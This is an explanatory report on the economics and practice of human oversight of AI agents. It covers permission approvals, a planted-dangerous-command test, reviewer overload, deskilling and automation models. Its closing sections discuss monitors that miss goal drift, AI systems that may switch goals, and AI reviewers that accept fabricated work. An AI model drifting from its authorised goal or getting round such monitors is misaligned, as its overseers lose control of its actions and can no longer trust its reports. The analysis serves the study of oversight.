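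Google's Duplex, an earlier phone agent, had a similar arrangement. In 2019, about a quarter of its calls began with a human caller, and a person had to step in on 15% of the rest. A person was therefore involved in

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.15 \approx 36\%$$

of calls. The Meta test shows that human callers are still useful seven years later, though Duplex handled only a few kinds of call and Muse attempts more. Human help has costs of its own. Meta employees worried that contractors would see private information, and one reported that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call.

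### When approval becomes routine

Meta's contractors make the decisions themselves, so their contribution is obvious. A person who only approves an agent's actions can remain part of the process while contributing almost nothing.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands. To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, which is $d$ for this kind of mistake, someone has to plant some among the requests.

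Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding project in a test environment. They knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then put the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that blocks actions it considers too risky. The published totals imply these results:

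| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. If both had to approve every command, they would have caught 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. So human approval would add very little, even without the errors people make when they combine their judgment with an AI's.

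Fatigue is a likely cause. Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code, since nothing they cared about was at risk. Anthropic published the experiment when it announced that auto mode would replace manual approval by default, so it had an interest in the result. The experiment doesn't show how often auto mode blocks harmless commands.

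Data from real use shows a similar pattern. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so auto mode may not explain all of the difference.

People are much less passive when Claude shows them a plan, rejecting 39% of plans compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan lays out the whole intended change before any work is done, so the user has something worth judging. A rejection may only mean the user wanted something different, but she must at least have read the plan. Similarly, an agency could have the caseworker carefully review the new letter template and deadline instead of clicking through hundreds of letters.

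Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that even this can fail, because experienced programmers often assume that an agent will do exactly what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes its tests. The paper has no new data, but it connects agents to decades of research on automation. Its phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" summarises an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about what is going on, so she is least prepared when she has to step in.

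On this account, $d$ can fall because $e$ has fallen. Suppose the agency's agent improves, so that 5% of its letters contain a mistake instead of 10%. The caseworker now meets fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are subtler, so her detection rate drops from 80% to 40%. The share of bad letters that reach claimants is

$$e \times (1-d)$$

which rises from 2% to 3%. The agent is better and the caseworker is still at her desk, yet claimants get more bad letters than before. Her skill may not have changed at all, in which case the capability gap is still there but the agency no longer benefits from it.

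Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding deliberate pauses at important steps, designing displays that help people regain their bearings, and rotating staff before their attention fades. They also worry that if people approve bad work, future models trained on that feedback may learn to produce more of it.

Researchers call it overreliance when people accept a wrong output or delegate something they shouldn't. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 reported AI incidents. The number involving overreliance grew between 2015 and 2025 as more people used AI, but these incidents made up a sustained share of the total. The increase is therefore not clear evidence that people have become more careless.

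### More work than reviewers can read

Even an attentive reviewer runs out of time if the volume of work grows enough. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose the caseworker used to review 40 letters a day at ten minutes each. If the number of letters also grew eightfold, she would have 75 seconds for each in the same working day. She could spot a missing date in that time, but not look up what happened the last time the agency used that wording.

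Human code review now limits how much faster Anthropic can progress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If review takes a fifth of the time needed for a change, the company can work at most five times faster, even if agents do everything else instantly. Any further gain has to come from reviewing faster or reviewing less. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before engineers merge them. A company could cut human review to gain speed even if it believed that people still caught more errors than AI reviewers did.

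vLLM and SGLang, two open-source projects that make software for running language models, show what can happen when reviewers keep their role. Contributors propose changes in pull requests, and a maintainer decides whether to merge each one into the shared code. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, counted all 33,228 pull requests merged in the two projects up to June 2026. The table compares each project's early months with the average from January 2025 on.

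| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per month | 38 → 797 | 42 → 743 |
| Contributors per month | 12 → 274 | 14 → 186 |
| Comments per merged request | 0.87 → 3.63 | 0.74 → 2.81 |

Maintainers haven't kept up with pull requests. For every 100 that contributors opened in a month, the number merged that month fell from 69 to 54 in vLLM and from 70 to 62 in SGLang. Half of the merged requests still took about a day or less, but the slowest tenth took more than two weeks. The typical request stayed about the same size.

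It is less clear that AI caused any of this. Merged requests per contributor stayed at about three a month in vLLM and rose from three to four in SGLang, so most of the growth came from having more contributors. Li and colleagues call it "overwhelmingly human-driven" because accounts registered as bots submitted fewer than 0.2% of the merged requests. But people can submit an agent's code under their own names, and the researchers couldn't measure how often they did.

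In their discussion, Li and colleagues describe a widening "Judgment Gap" between what agents can carry out and what engineering leaders need, such as knowing when not to build a feature. Their data don't show this gap, because none of their seven measures covers how well agents or people make such decisions, or how that has changed. A queue of unreviewed requests would also grow if hundreds of human newcomers joined a project that had no agents.

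The study shows that checking can stay thorough when work piles up. Discussion of each request roughly quadrupled, and automated comments probably account for no more than a fifth of that increase. The maintainers seem to have let the queue grow rather than rush their reviews, but a company with a deadline might shorten them.

### Skills that people stop practising

A capability gap also shrinks if people get worse at the task. The best-known measurement of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they did so in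 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

These were experienced doctors, so the drop is worrying, but the study wasn't randomised. The centres did 795 examinations in the earlier period and nearly 1,400 in the later one, so doctors may have been more rushed. The patients they examined without AI may also have differed from the earlier ones. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the highlighted box, a habit they could perhaps unlearn faster than they could regain a lost skill.

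For programmers, the clearest evidence concerns skills they never acquire. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% and the others 67%, with the largest difference on questions about finding bugs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. Within the AI group, those who asked the assistant to explain things learned far more than those who had it write the code.

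People can also lose track of their work. One Anthropic employee reported that they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

One reply is that skills shift instead of vanishing. Calculators made people slower at mental arithmetic, and few employers mind. Ibrahim and colleagues accept the example but argue that it depends on the calculator being reliable, the skill being narrow and errors usually doing little harm. Language models are less reliable, and people use them for reasoning, writing and judgment, the same skills they need to notice a model's mistakes. By this standard, the caseworker could safely forget how to calculate an entitlement by hand, but not how to tell that forty identical rents are odd.

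The study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions partly supports the reply. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Training as a programmer therefore made only a modest difference, and knowing the problem mattered more. An accountant who knows which rules a program must enforce can direct an agent without being able to write the program herself, though she probably learned those rules by doing accounts.

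### Fewer junior posts

Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* argues that beginners gain the most from AI today, but that it lets them skip the effort through which earlier beginners developed judgment. Employers may not notice, because they often promote people for their early output, which AI raises whether or not the person has learned anything. Rohde argues similarly that managers who see good output believe they have replaced a skill, so they hire fewer juniors across the organisation and notice the loss only when something unusual breaks. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source offers new data.

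*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses American payroll records to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The gap has since widened. AI may not be the only cause, because technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The connection to AI is more direct at OpenAI, where the senior researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, and the company expects to offer few internships.

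Brown may well be right about the tasks, but his comparison leaves out that an internship also trains people to judge later whether a research project is worth doing. An employer that cuts internships could therefore end up short of people for senior work, even if AI does the junior work better.

Training people to supervise agents may take less time than training them to do the whole job. In the Claude Code data, most of the gain from expertise came in moving from novice to intermediate, and experts did only modestly better than intermediates. If the same is true of benefits work, a new caseworker might need to spend one year drafting letters herself instead of fifteen. The agency could test this by planting errors in the queue and checking whether she catches more of them than a colleague who has used the agent since starting the job.

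## When a firm would still pay for human judgment

Training a caseworker for a year makes sense only if the agency will still want her judgment afterwards. Even if she is better than the AI agent at something, her contribution has to be worth more than she costs, and its worth can rise or fall as AI models improve. Economists have modelled several ways this could go. Their work shows which assumptions decide the outcome, but it can't be used to predict when a job will end, because an economic model only works out what follows from its assumptions.

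### Prediction and judgment

One influential model divides every decision into two parts. In the terms of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, prediction uses known information to produce new information, and judgment works out how much each possible outcome matters. A bank that sees a card payment can predict how likely the payment is to be genuine. It also has to judge how much it gains by approving a genuine payment, $g$, and how much it loses by approving a fraudulent one, $l$. If $p$ is the chance that the payment is genuine, the bank should approve it when

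$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l, \quad \text{that is, } p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If a fraud costs a bank nine times what it gains from a genuine payment, the bank should approve only payments that are more than 90% likely to be genuine. The bank can estimate that probability from records of past fraud, but somebody has to decide how bad it is to decline a loyal customer's genuine payment.

Judgment in this sense is narrower than institutional judgment because it excludes prediction. The caseworker is predicting when she foresees that a shorter deadline will flood the appeals office, and judging when she decides that months of delay for other claimants matter more than finishing each case two weeks sooner.

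Judgment usually becomes more valuable as predictions become easier to get. Working out how much an outcome matters takes time, and a prediction shows which outcomes deserve that time. Suppose a claimant's missed reply could have ten explanations, and the right response to each takes an hour to work out. The caseworker can't spend ten hours on one claimant, so she applies a standard rule. If an agent tells her which explanation is correct, she can find a better response than the rule in one hour. In the model, prediction and judgment become substitutes when judgment is so quick that she would have considered every possibility even without a prediction.

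However, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that some judgment loses value. Suppose the agency can pay a new claim immediately or send it for a full review. A review is worth 0, immediate payment of a valid claim is worth 4, and immediate payment of an invalid one is worth −6. If half the claims are valid, immediate payment is worth −1 on average, so the agency reviews every claim.

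Suppose the caseworker learns that a claimant is about to be evicted, which raises the value of paying a valid claim immediately to 9. The average is now 1.5, so she should pay without a review. With another claimant, she realises that an early payment would cut off a second benefit, which lowers the value of paying a valid claim immediately to −1. This doesn't change her decision, because she would have sent the claim to review anyway.

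An agent that can tell which claims are valid reverses both results. The agency now pays every valid claim immediately, so knowing about the eviction no longer changes the decision. But knowing about the second benefit does, because it prevents a harmful payment. Better prediction makes spotting reasons to go ahead less useful and spotting reasons to hold back more useful. The caseworker's objection to the 14-day deadline and the warnings Claudia Sahm wants from the president's economists are both reasons to hold back.

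In the same model, a person who oversees many kinds of decision gets worse at each of them, so she should leave the kinds where her judgment matters least entirely to the machine, even though she would improve them if she looked. If decisions where her judgment matters a lot become more common, she should hand over even more of the other kinds so that she can concentrate on these. Some of the Claude Code users who approve nearly every request may be making this choice sensibly, though the planted commands showed how much they can miss.

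### When past choices can replace judgment

The 2019 model assumes that machines can't work out how much outcomes matter because "it is not a prediction problem". Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who created the model, had already questioned this in a chapter of *Prediction Machines* (2018). The chapter describes how Waymo's cars had to learn to brake gently for their passengers' comfort. Driving involves thousands of such decisions, too many to write down, so developers train the cars instead.

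Something similar could happen to the caseworker. Each time she overrules the agent, she leaves a record of what she considers unacceptable. With enough of these records, the agent could predict when she would object. Gong and colleagues have already trained a model that learned an academic field's standards from a few thousand past journal decisions. Once a model can predict a judgment, further improvements in prediction reduce the value of having a person make it.

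Agrawal and colleagues list three limits on this process. Workers who expect the machine to replace them may refuse to train it or sabotage the training. Some situations are too rare to produce enough examples. And people may keep private some of the information a decision depends on. Rarity is probably the weakest of these limits now, because a language model can apply a written ruling it has seen only once. The incentive to withhold knowledge could last longer, since it grows as the machine gets better at using what workers reveal.

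Even in the original model, people don't always have the advantage in rare situations. A machine can handle common situations because someone already knows the right response. It can also handle very rare ones that nobody can predict, because the best available response is a standard rule, which a machine can apply. People are most useful in between, where a good prediction is available but nobody has yet decided how to respond to it. As models improve, they can predict more of the rare situations, which adds to this middle group, while more situations leave it as organisations record their answers.

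A later version of the theory gives a bigger role to noticing. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, consider a worker who keeps improving a piece of work until she can't see anything else to improve. If she has a chance $\gamma$ of spotting an opportunity each time, and each improvement is worth $M$ after the cost of making it, the expected value of the whole process is

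$$V = \frac{\gamma M}{1-\gamma}$$

If $M$ is $100, a worker with a $\gamma$ of 0.8 produces $400 and one with a $\gamma$ of 0.9 produces $900. A tool that doubles $M$ raises these to $800 and $1,800, so the gap between the two workers also doubles. Agrawal and colleagues call this skill "opportunity judgment" and conclude that it always becomes more valuable as tools improve. They add that better tools may make full automation less attractive, because automating a process requires specifying the judgment in advance.

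This conclusion assumes that the tool doesn't change $\gamma$. If an agent spots opportunities at a rate of 0.9 by itself, the worker whose rate is 0.8 adds nothing, and the other worker is useful only if she notices different things. The paper acknowledges that generative AI can supply some judgment. The top score on HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents notice missing information, rose steeply within months, so we shouldn't treat noticing as a uniquely human ability.

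### The last step of ten

The caseworker's value depends both on how good she is at one decision and on how well everything around that decision goes. The economist Michael Kremer described this in 1993. When every part of a product has to work, one bad part wastes the effort that went into all the others. He named his theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

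Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to jobs that AI partly takes over. Suppose that a benefits case has ten steps, that all ten must succeed, and that they succeed or fail independently. The agent does the first nine, each with a chance of success $q$. On the last step, a person succeeds 95% of the time and the agent succeeds a share $a$ of the time. Using the person for the last step therefore raises overall success by

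$$q^9\,(0.95 - a)$$

| Agent on each of the first nine steps | Agent on the last step | Success with a person on the last step | Success with the agent alone | The person adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 12.8% | 9.4% | about 3 points |
| 99% | 70% | 86.8% | 63.9% | about 23 points |
| 99% | 95% | 86.8% | 86.8% | nothing |

In the first row, most cases have already failed before they reach the person, so her skill is usually wasted. In the second row, her skill is the same, but nine in ten cases reach her in good condition. If a successful case is worth $1,000, the agency would pay at most $34 a case for her help in the first row, $228 in the second, and nothing in the third.

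Her value can rise even while the agent is catching up with her. Suppose the agent's success on the last step goes from 70% to 75% and then to 80% over two generations of models, while its success on each earlier step goes from 80% to 90% and then to 95%. Her lead on the last step shrinks from 25 points to 15, but her contribution to overall success grows from 3 points to 8 and then to 9. If the next generation reaches 99% on each early step and 90% on the last, her contribution falls to about 5 points, and another five-point gain on the last step would reduce it to zero.

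An agency that measured human-in-the-loop dependency every year would see it rise for most of this period. It might conclude that it needed more people and hire them shortly before it stopped needing them. The agency could see the change coming earlier by testing the agent alone on the last step, because the capability gap there shrinks with every generation.

In Gans and Goldfarb's own model, people also do better work when they have fewer things to do. A caseworker who once divided her day among ten steps can spend all of it on the tenth. If the extra time raised her success rate from 95% to 98%, she would add nearly 26 points in the second row instead of 23. Labour income in the model can therefore rise under partial automation.

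Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the term "weak links" for similar limits on a whole economy. Even infinite progress on one task does little if output still depends on tasks that haven't improved. In the simplest version, if tasks that make up a share $s$ of total cost become free and instant and the others don't change, output can rise by a factor of at most $1/(1-s)$. Automating 90% of the work would then make the economy at most ten times larger. People are in a strong position as long as only they can do the remaining 10%, but this doesn't explain why AI would remain unable to do it.

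Bottlenecks also make automation happen in jumps. Automating one step changes how much a firm gains by automating the others, so the firm may automate nothing for years and then many steps at once, even if AI quality improves smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that steps done by AI tend to come in unbroken chains, and that a step is more likely to go to AI if its neighbours already have. In such a chain, it can be best to give AI a step that a person would do better. The agency might do this if the caseworker would have to stop mid-case and read the file for twenty minutes to improve one step slightly. Even if her lead on that step never shrank, it might not justify interrupting the agent.

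### A more valuable step can need fewer people

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, points out that a firm might instead employ fewer people. If an AI agent does nine of the ten hours of work in each case at a benefits agency, the agency needs the same number of caseworkers only if it handles ten times as many cases. A law firm might attract some of that extra work by cutting its prices, but a benefits agency can't, because the number of eligible people hardly depends on how cheaply it processes claims.

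The time saved may also be smaller than the share of cases the agent handles. Bainbridge's irony was that automation leaves the hard parts to the operator, and *The Last Human Gate* (2026) restates this as a question of how many staff hours are saved. If the agent completes 90% of cases but the other 10% used to take 40% of the staff's hours, it saves at most 60% of those hours. It saves less if staff also have to work out which cases are difficult.

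Whether the remaining caseworkers earn more depends on what the agent took over. Gans cites work by David Autor and Neil Thompson showing that if AI removes the easy parts of a job, fewer people are qualified to do the rest, so wages can rise while employment falls. If it removes the hardest parts, more people can do the job, so employment can rise while wages fall. Filling in forms is the easy part of the caseworker's job, so she may be better paid for a while, with fewer colleagues.

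Her bargaining position can weaken before the agency replaces her. In the second row of the table, losing her would cost the agency $228 a case. Once the agent reaches 90% on the last step, that loss falls to about $46, so she can't negotiate for much more than that even though her skill hasn't changed. Gans expects wages to become less predictable once full automation is a credible alternative, because the worker's contribution may still be growing while the firm's alternative to her improves.

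### Why the last few per cent cost so much

An agency could also keep people because replacing them completely would cost too much. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that partial automation will often be the cheapest arrangement, even in the long run.

The argument rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's accuracy improves predictably with more data, more training and a larger model. Each improvement costs more than the last, while the labour it saves is roughly proportional to the uncertainty the AI removes. A firm should therefore stop raising accuracy when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves, and have people do the remaining work.

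We can see how this works with invented numbers. Let $x$ be the share of the work left to people. Suppose the agency would pay $100,000 a year for people to do all of it, and that an AI system that leaves them a share $x$ costs $\$500/x^2$. The total cost is

$$100{,}000\,x + \frac{500}{x^2}$$

which is lowest when $x$ is about 0.22. The agency pays people about $21,500 and spends $10,800 on AI. It could cut the human share to 1%, but the system would then cost $5 million. Near-full automation is technically within reach in this example, but it makes no financial sense.

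Li and colleagues estimate such costs for computer vision, where researchers have measured scaling laws in detail. They identified 420 tasks across 263 American occupations that involve looking at something a vision system might recognise. They surveyed 3,778 people who knew the work to find out how much accuracy each task needs, and used GPT-4o to break the tasks into separate visual decisions. They then combined these results with data on wages, employment and firm size.

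The method converts accuracy into hours saved using a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Choosing among sixteen equally likely diagnoses means resolving $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of uncertainty. If an AI system narrows the list to two, the person has only one bit left to resolve, so three quarters of the work counts as saved. This draws on experiments in which people took longer to choose when they faced more uncertainty. But a doctor who suspects that the right diagnosis isn't on the shortlist has to consider the other fourteen again, so the method could overstate the savings where the AI makes mistakes that people need to catch.

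The main estimate is that firms acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision-related tasks. Most of the saving comes from partial automation. Firms would tend to leave people a larger share of complex tasks that involve many separate decisions.

The figure depends heavily on each firm paying for its own system. Li and colleagues also model a single AI service that every firm with the same task can use. Dividing the development cost among many users substantially raises the share of pay worth automating, and firms that adopt such a service typically automate the large majority of the task. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that partial automation will last, because most firms already rent general models from a few large suppliers instead of building their own.

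### Falling prices for the same ability

Li and colleagues hold the prices of computing and data fixed, but the price of a given AI ability has fallen fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in March 2025 that the price of matching a fixed benchmark score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls were recent and may not have continued. Newer models also often use more text to solve a problem, so the cost of a finished task can fall more slowly than the price per word.

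In the invented example, making the AI system 100 times cheaper reduces the best human share from 22% to under 5%. Another hundredfold reduction in cost lowers the share to 1%. Sharing the original system's cost among 100 agencies would have the same effect as the first price cut. The cost curve is still steep, but the steepness starts to matter at a higher level of accuracy.

As written, the formula always leaves some work for people, because the cost of perfection is infinite. But real tasks don't require perfection. Suppose the agency could stop having people check the agent's work once $x$ fell to 2%, because its officers' own letters had never been better than that. At the original prices, a system that accurate would cost $1.25 million. After prices had fallen by a factor of about 240, it would cost around $5,200, slightly less than the best arrangement that included people. The human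 share would then drop from about 3.5% to zero in one step. At the median rate of decline that Epoch AI estimated, prices would fall that far in about seventeen months.

Cheaper computing can't do this alone if much of the cost is for data. Suppose the officers' time labelling examples makes up a fifth of the system's cost and never gets cheaper. Then even free computing would only cut the system's cost to a fifth, and the best human share would settle at about 13%. Li and colleagues' result could therefore survive falling prices where every new example needs an expert, but that is less likely where the organisation already has the examples, as academic journals do.

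Price trends also apply only to abilities that some model already has. The general models that Gong and colleagues tested were poor at applying the journals' standards, and a newer one was no better, so falling prices would only have made the same poor answers cheaper. For this kind of institutional judgment, the agency should first check whether any available model meets its standard. If one does, we should expect the price to fall quickly.

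### Who checks the work

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that checking could become the job that keeps people employed, because agents can produce far more work than people can read. Automating a task keeps getting cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which don't get cheaper in the same way. In their view, this makes verification the scarce input and makes people who can do it reliably more valuable. Catalini, Hui and Wu also expect firms to release unverified work, because a firm that does so keeps the savings while others bear some of the harm.

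The argument is much weaker if AI can also verify work. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) treats evaluation as the next thing to become cheap, after prediction and producing plausible text. This has already happened for some tasks. Anthropic's automated check, for example, caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did. But cheap evaluation isn't always reliable. AI reviewers have accepted fabricated papers even after noting signs of fabrication.

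Suppose the agent writes 1,000 letters, 100 of them are bad, and an AI checker catches 90. A second AI checker that misses nearly the same letters might catch only one of the remaining ten. The caseworker might catch three, because she makes different mistakes. She is the better second checker even if she would have caught far fewer of the original 100 than the second AI. But at ten minutes a letter, reading the 910 that passed would take her about 152 hours, or 51 hours for each bad letter found. The agency would pay for that only if a bad letter did a lot of damage.

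The agency would get more from her by having her read a sample. If she reads 300 randomly chosen letters that the checker has passed and finds nothing wrong, the agency can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the letters it passes are bad. Reading them takes 50 hours whether the agent writes 10,000 letters or 10 million, so human checking doesn't have to grow with the AI's output. One agency, or even one supplier that serves many agencies, might need only a few people to do it.

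The calculation assumes that she recognises every bad letter she reads. If she notices only 40% of them, she needs a sample of 750. She also has to start again whenever the model, the letters or the rules change in a way that might affect the errors. Sampling is impractical for rare disasters, because she would have to read about 300,000 letters to be equally confident that fewer than one in 100,000 will cut off a payment someone needs to survive. The agency instead needs someone to think of how such failures might happen and test for them directly. This is closer to tacit detection than to reading letters, and people will keep this work for as long as they are better at it than the models.

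### Wages when no bottleneck needs people

All these arguments for paying people depend on firms needing something that AI can't do as well or as cheaply. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) reviews the standard task model. In this model, moving a task from people to machines lowers a firm's costs, which raises productivity, but it also takes work away from the people who did the task. Workers as a group can still gain if the lower costs increase demand for the tasks they keep.

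In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo asks what happens when that process reaches its end. He assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He divides work into bottlenecks, which the economy must do more of to grow, and supplementary work, which it can grow without. As computing power expands, machines take over every bottleneck, though people may keep some of the supplementary work.

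Wages then depend on the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. If reproducing an hour of the caseworker's work takes $30 of computing, no employer will pay her more than $30 an hour. Her wage could still be high, since computing could be expensive if it had many other valuable uses. But people's share of total income shrinks towards zero as computing grows. Suppose there are a million workers and enough computing to do the work of another million. Workers then receive half of all income. When computing grows to the equivalent of 99 million workers, they receive 1%, although their pay hasn't changed.

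*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. One of its proofs assumes that the useful data for every task keeps growing in step with the total amount of data. Machines then become more productive without limit at every task, and eventually they are cheaper than people at almost all of them. The assumption may not hold for consequence modelling. Organisations get little clear feedback on their decisions, so useful data for this task may grow much more slowly than data for coding.

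Neither model estimates how long the transition would take. Both also leave out rules that reserve a decision for a person regardless of cost. Such a rule could keep the caseworker in her job after she had lost her last advantage.

### Choosing what to build

Models like Restrepo's assume that AI will become able to do all the work. Unger and Narayanan, an economist and a computer scientist, reply that this is one possible direction for the technology and that people can choose others. They accept some automation but think AI research puts too much effort into systems that replace workers and too little into systems that work with them, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science.

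Unger and Narayanan propose "white-box" agents that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so that a person can change work in progress. These agents would also respond fast enough for a real conversation and accept guidance throughout a task. Most current agents take an instruction and return later with a result. They illustrate the difference by imagining that programmers had never published source code. Coding agents would then have learned to produce finished software that nobody could read or edit, and programmers would have had a much smaller role in producing it.

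Tests also influence what developers build. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that benchmarks comparing AI alone with people alone push the field towards replacing people, and they want more tests of how well people and AI do together. They cite Anthropic's figures on Claude use, in which the share of tasks classed as helping a person rather than replacing one rose from 47% in 2025 to 52%. This is some evidence against a steady drift towards full automation, but the figures cover only one company's users, and a task can change category without anyone's job changing.

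Better collaborative tools could make the caseworker useful for longer. In the Amin model, she began to do harm because she couldn't see which of the agent's clues she already had. A white-box agent, which shows its reasoning, would let her see this. But if the agent eventually has all her information, seeing its reasoning won't give her anything to add, and the agency would still save money by leaving her out. For her to stay involved, developers would have to keep building tools for her when a cheaper product could work without her, and the agency would have to keep buying them.

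White-box agents also need detailed records of how people do their work, which most professions don't have. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting such records to replace workers. If a hundred caseworkers let an agent record every change they make to a letter and why they made it, the agency gets both a much better assistant and the training data for an agent that could write the letters without them.

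## Authority, liability and trust as reasons to keep a person

Suppose the agency builds that agent and it works. It predicts which wordings officers will reject and how a new deadline will affect the appeals office, and it detects odd batches as often as the caseworker does. It also has her case notes and phone calls, so the agency no longer needs her for her ability or information. The agency might still need a person to authorise decisions, to answer for mistakes, or to control an agent it doesn't trust. A better model doesn't directly remove any of these needs, but it isn't obvious that meeting them requires someone to read letters.

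### What a system's record leaves out

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that autonomous AI systems will always depend on human judgment. They define an anchor as a point where outside information or standards set by people enter the system. Their mathematics shows that a system sometimes needs outside information, but not that a person has to supply it.

The mathematics concerns goal drift, which happens when a system ends up pursuing a goal other than the one its owner authorised. Suppose a monitor looks for drift by reading the system's complete record, including its inputs, outputs and logs. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent has to update a particular service, which it can reach only through an alias, a name the network translates into an address. The alias may lead to the wrong service. If the right and wrong services respond in the same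 way, the agent leaves the same record $r$ in both cases. Any monitor $M$ that reads only the record then gives the same verdict $M(r)$ both times, so one verdict is wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

This holds for a model of any size, so scaling can't overcome it. But the proof doesn't assume that the monitor is a computer, so it also applies to a caseworker who reads the same record. Reliable information about where the alias leads would settle the question, and software can fetch that. Likewise, an agent with access to a library database can check whether a cited paper exists. The result applies only where two such matching records can occur, and somebody has to establish that for each system.

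Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. For example, a system could run another program and switch goals if that program ever stops. Predicting whether the system will keep its goal would then require knowing whether the program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide this for every program. This is a good reason to check systems while they run instead of certifying them once, but not a reason to have a person check them, because nobody has shown that people can solve Turing's problem either. Li and colleagues concede that a human solution would need "a separate argument".

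### Who may change the goal

The case for keeping a person rests instead on who is entitled to set goals. The paper covers only AI systems that serve human purposes, and it assigns authority over their goals to a person or an institution. An agent needs that authority to change a goal, but not to clarify one. If the agent asks whether "plain language" rules out legal terms, it needs information, which it might find for itself. If it shortens the deadline from 28 days to 14, it changes how the agency treats claimants. That change needs approval from the head of the agency, even if the agent correctly predicts that she would give it.

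This argument is convincing, but it follows almost directly from the starting assumption. A system that set its own goals would no longer serve human purposes in the paper's sense. It therefore can't persuade anyone who thinks AI systems should set some goals themselves, and the argument doesn't predict that people will keep this authority.

Human authority also requires very few people. A legislature can pass one rule that governs millions of letters, and a minister could authorise the agent to choose any deadline between 21 and 35 days. In both cases people would still hold authority, but the caseworker would have nothing to do.

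### How far apart the checks can be

Li and colleagues give a formula for how many steps an agent can take between checks. Suppose each step is correct with a probability of at least $p$, provided that all the earlier ones were. A run of $L$ steps is then entirely correct with a probability of at least $p^L$. If the agency wants this to be no lower than a target $\tau$, the longest run it can allow is

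$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

| Chance that each step is correct | Steps between checks, 50% target | Steps between checks, 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 2 |
| 99% | 68 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 105 |

The paper calculates the figures 13, 68 and 2, and the others come from the same formula. The formula suits long tasks in which each step builds on the last, such as moving the agency's case files to new software. With a 50% target, a 1,000-step job would need 77 checks at 95% reliability, 15 at 99% and two at 99.9%. But a 50% target is low, because up to half of the runs may contain an error by the time of the check.

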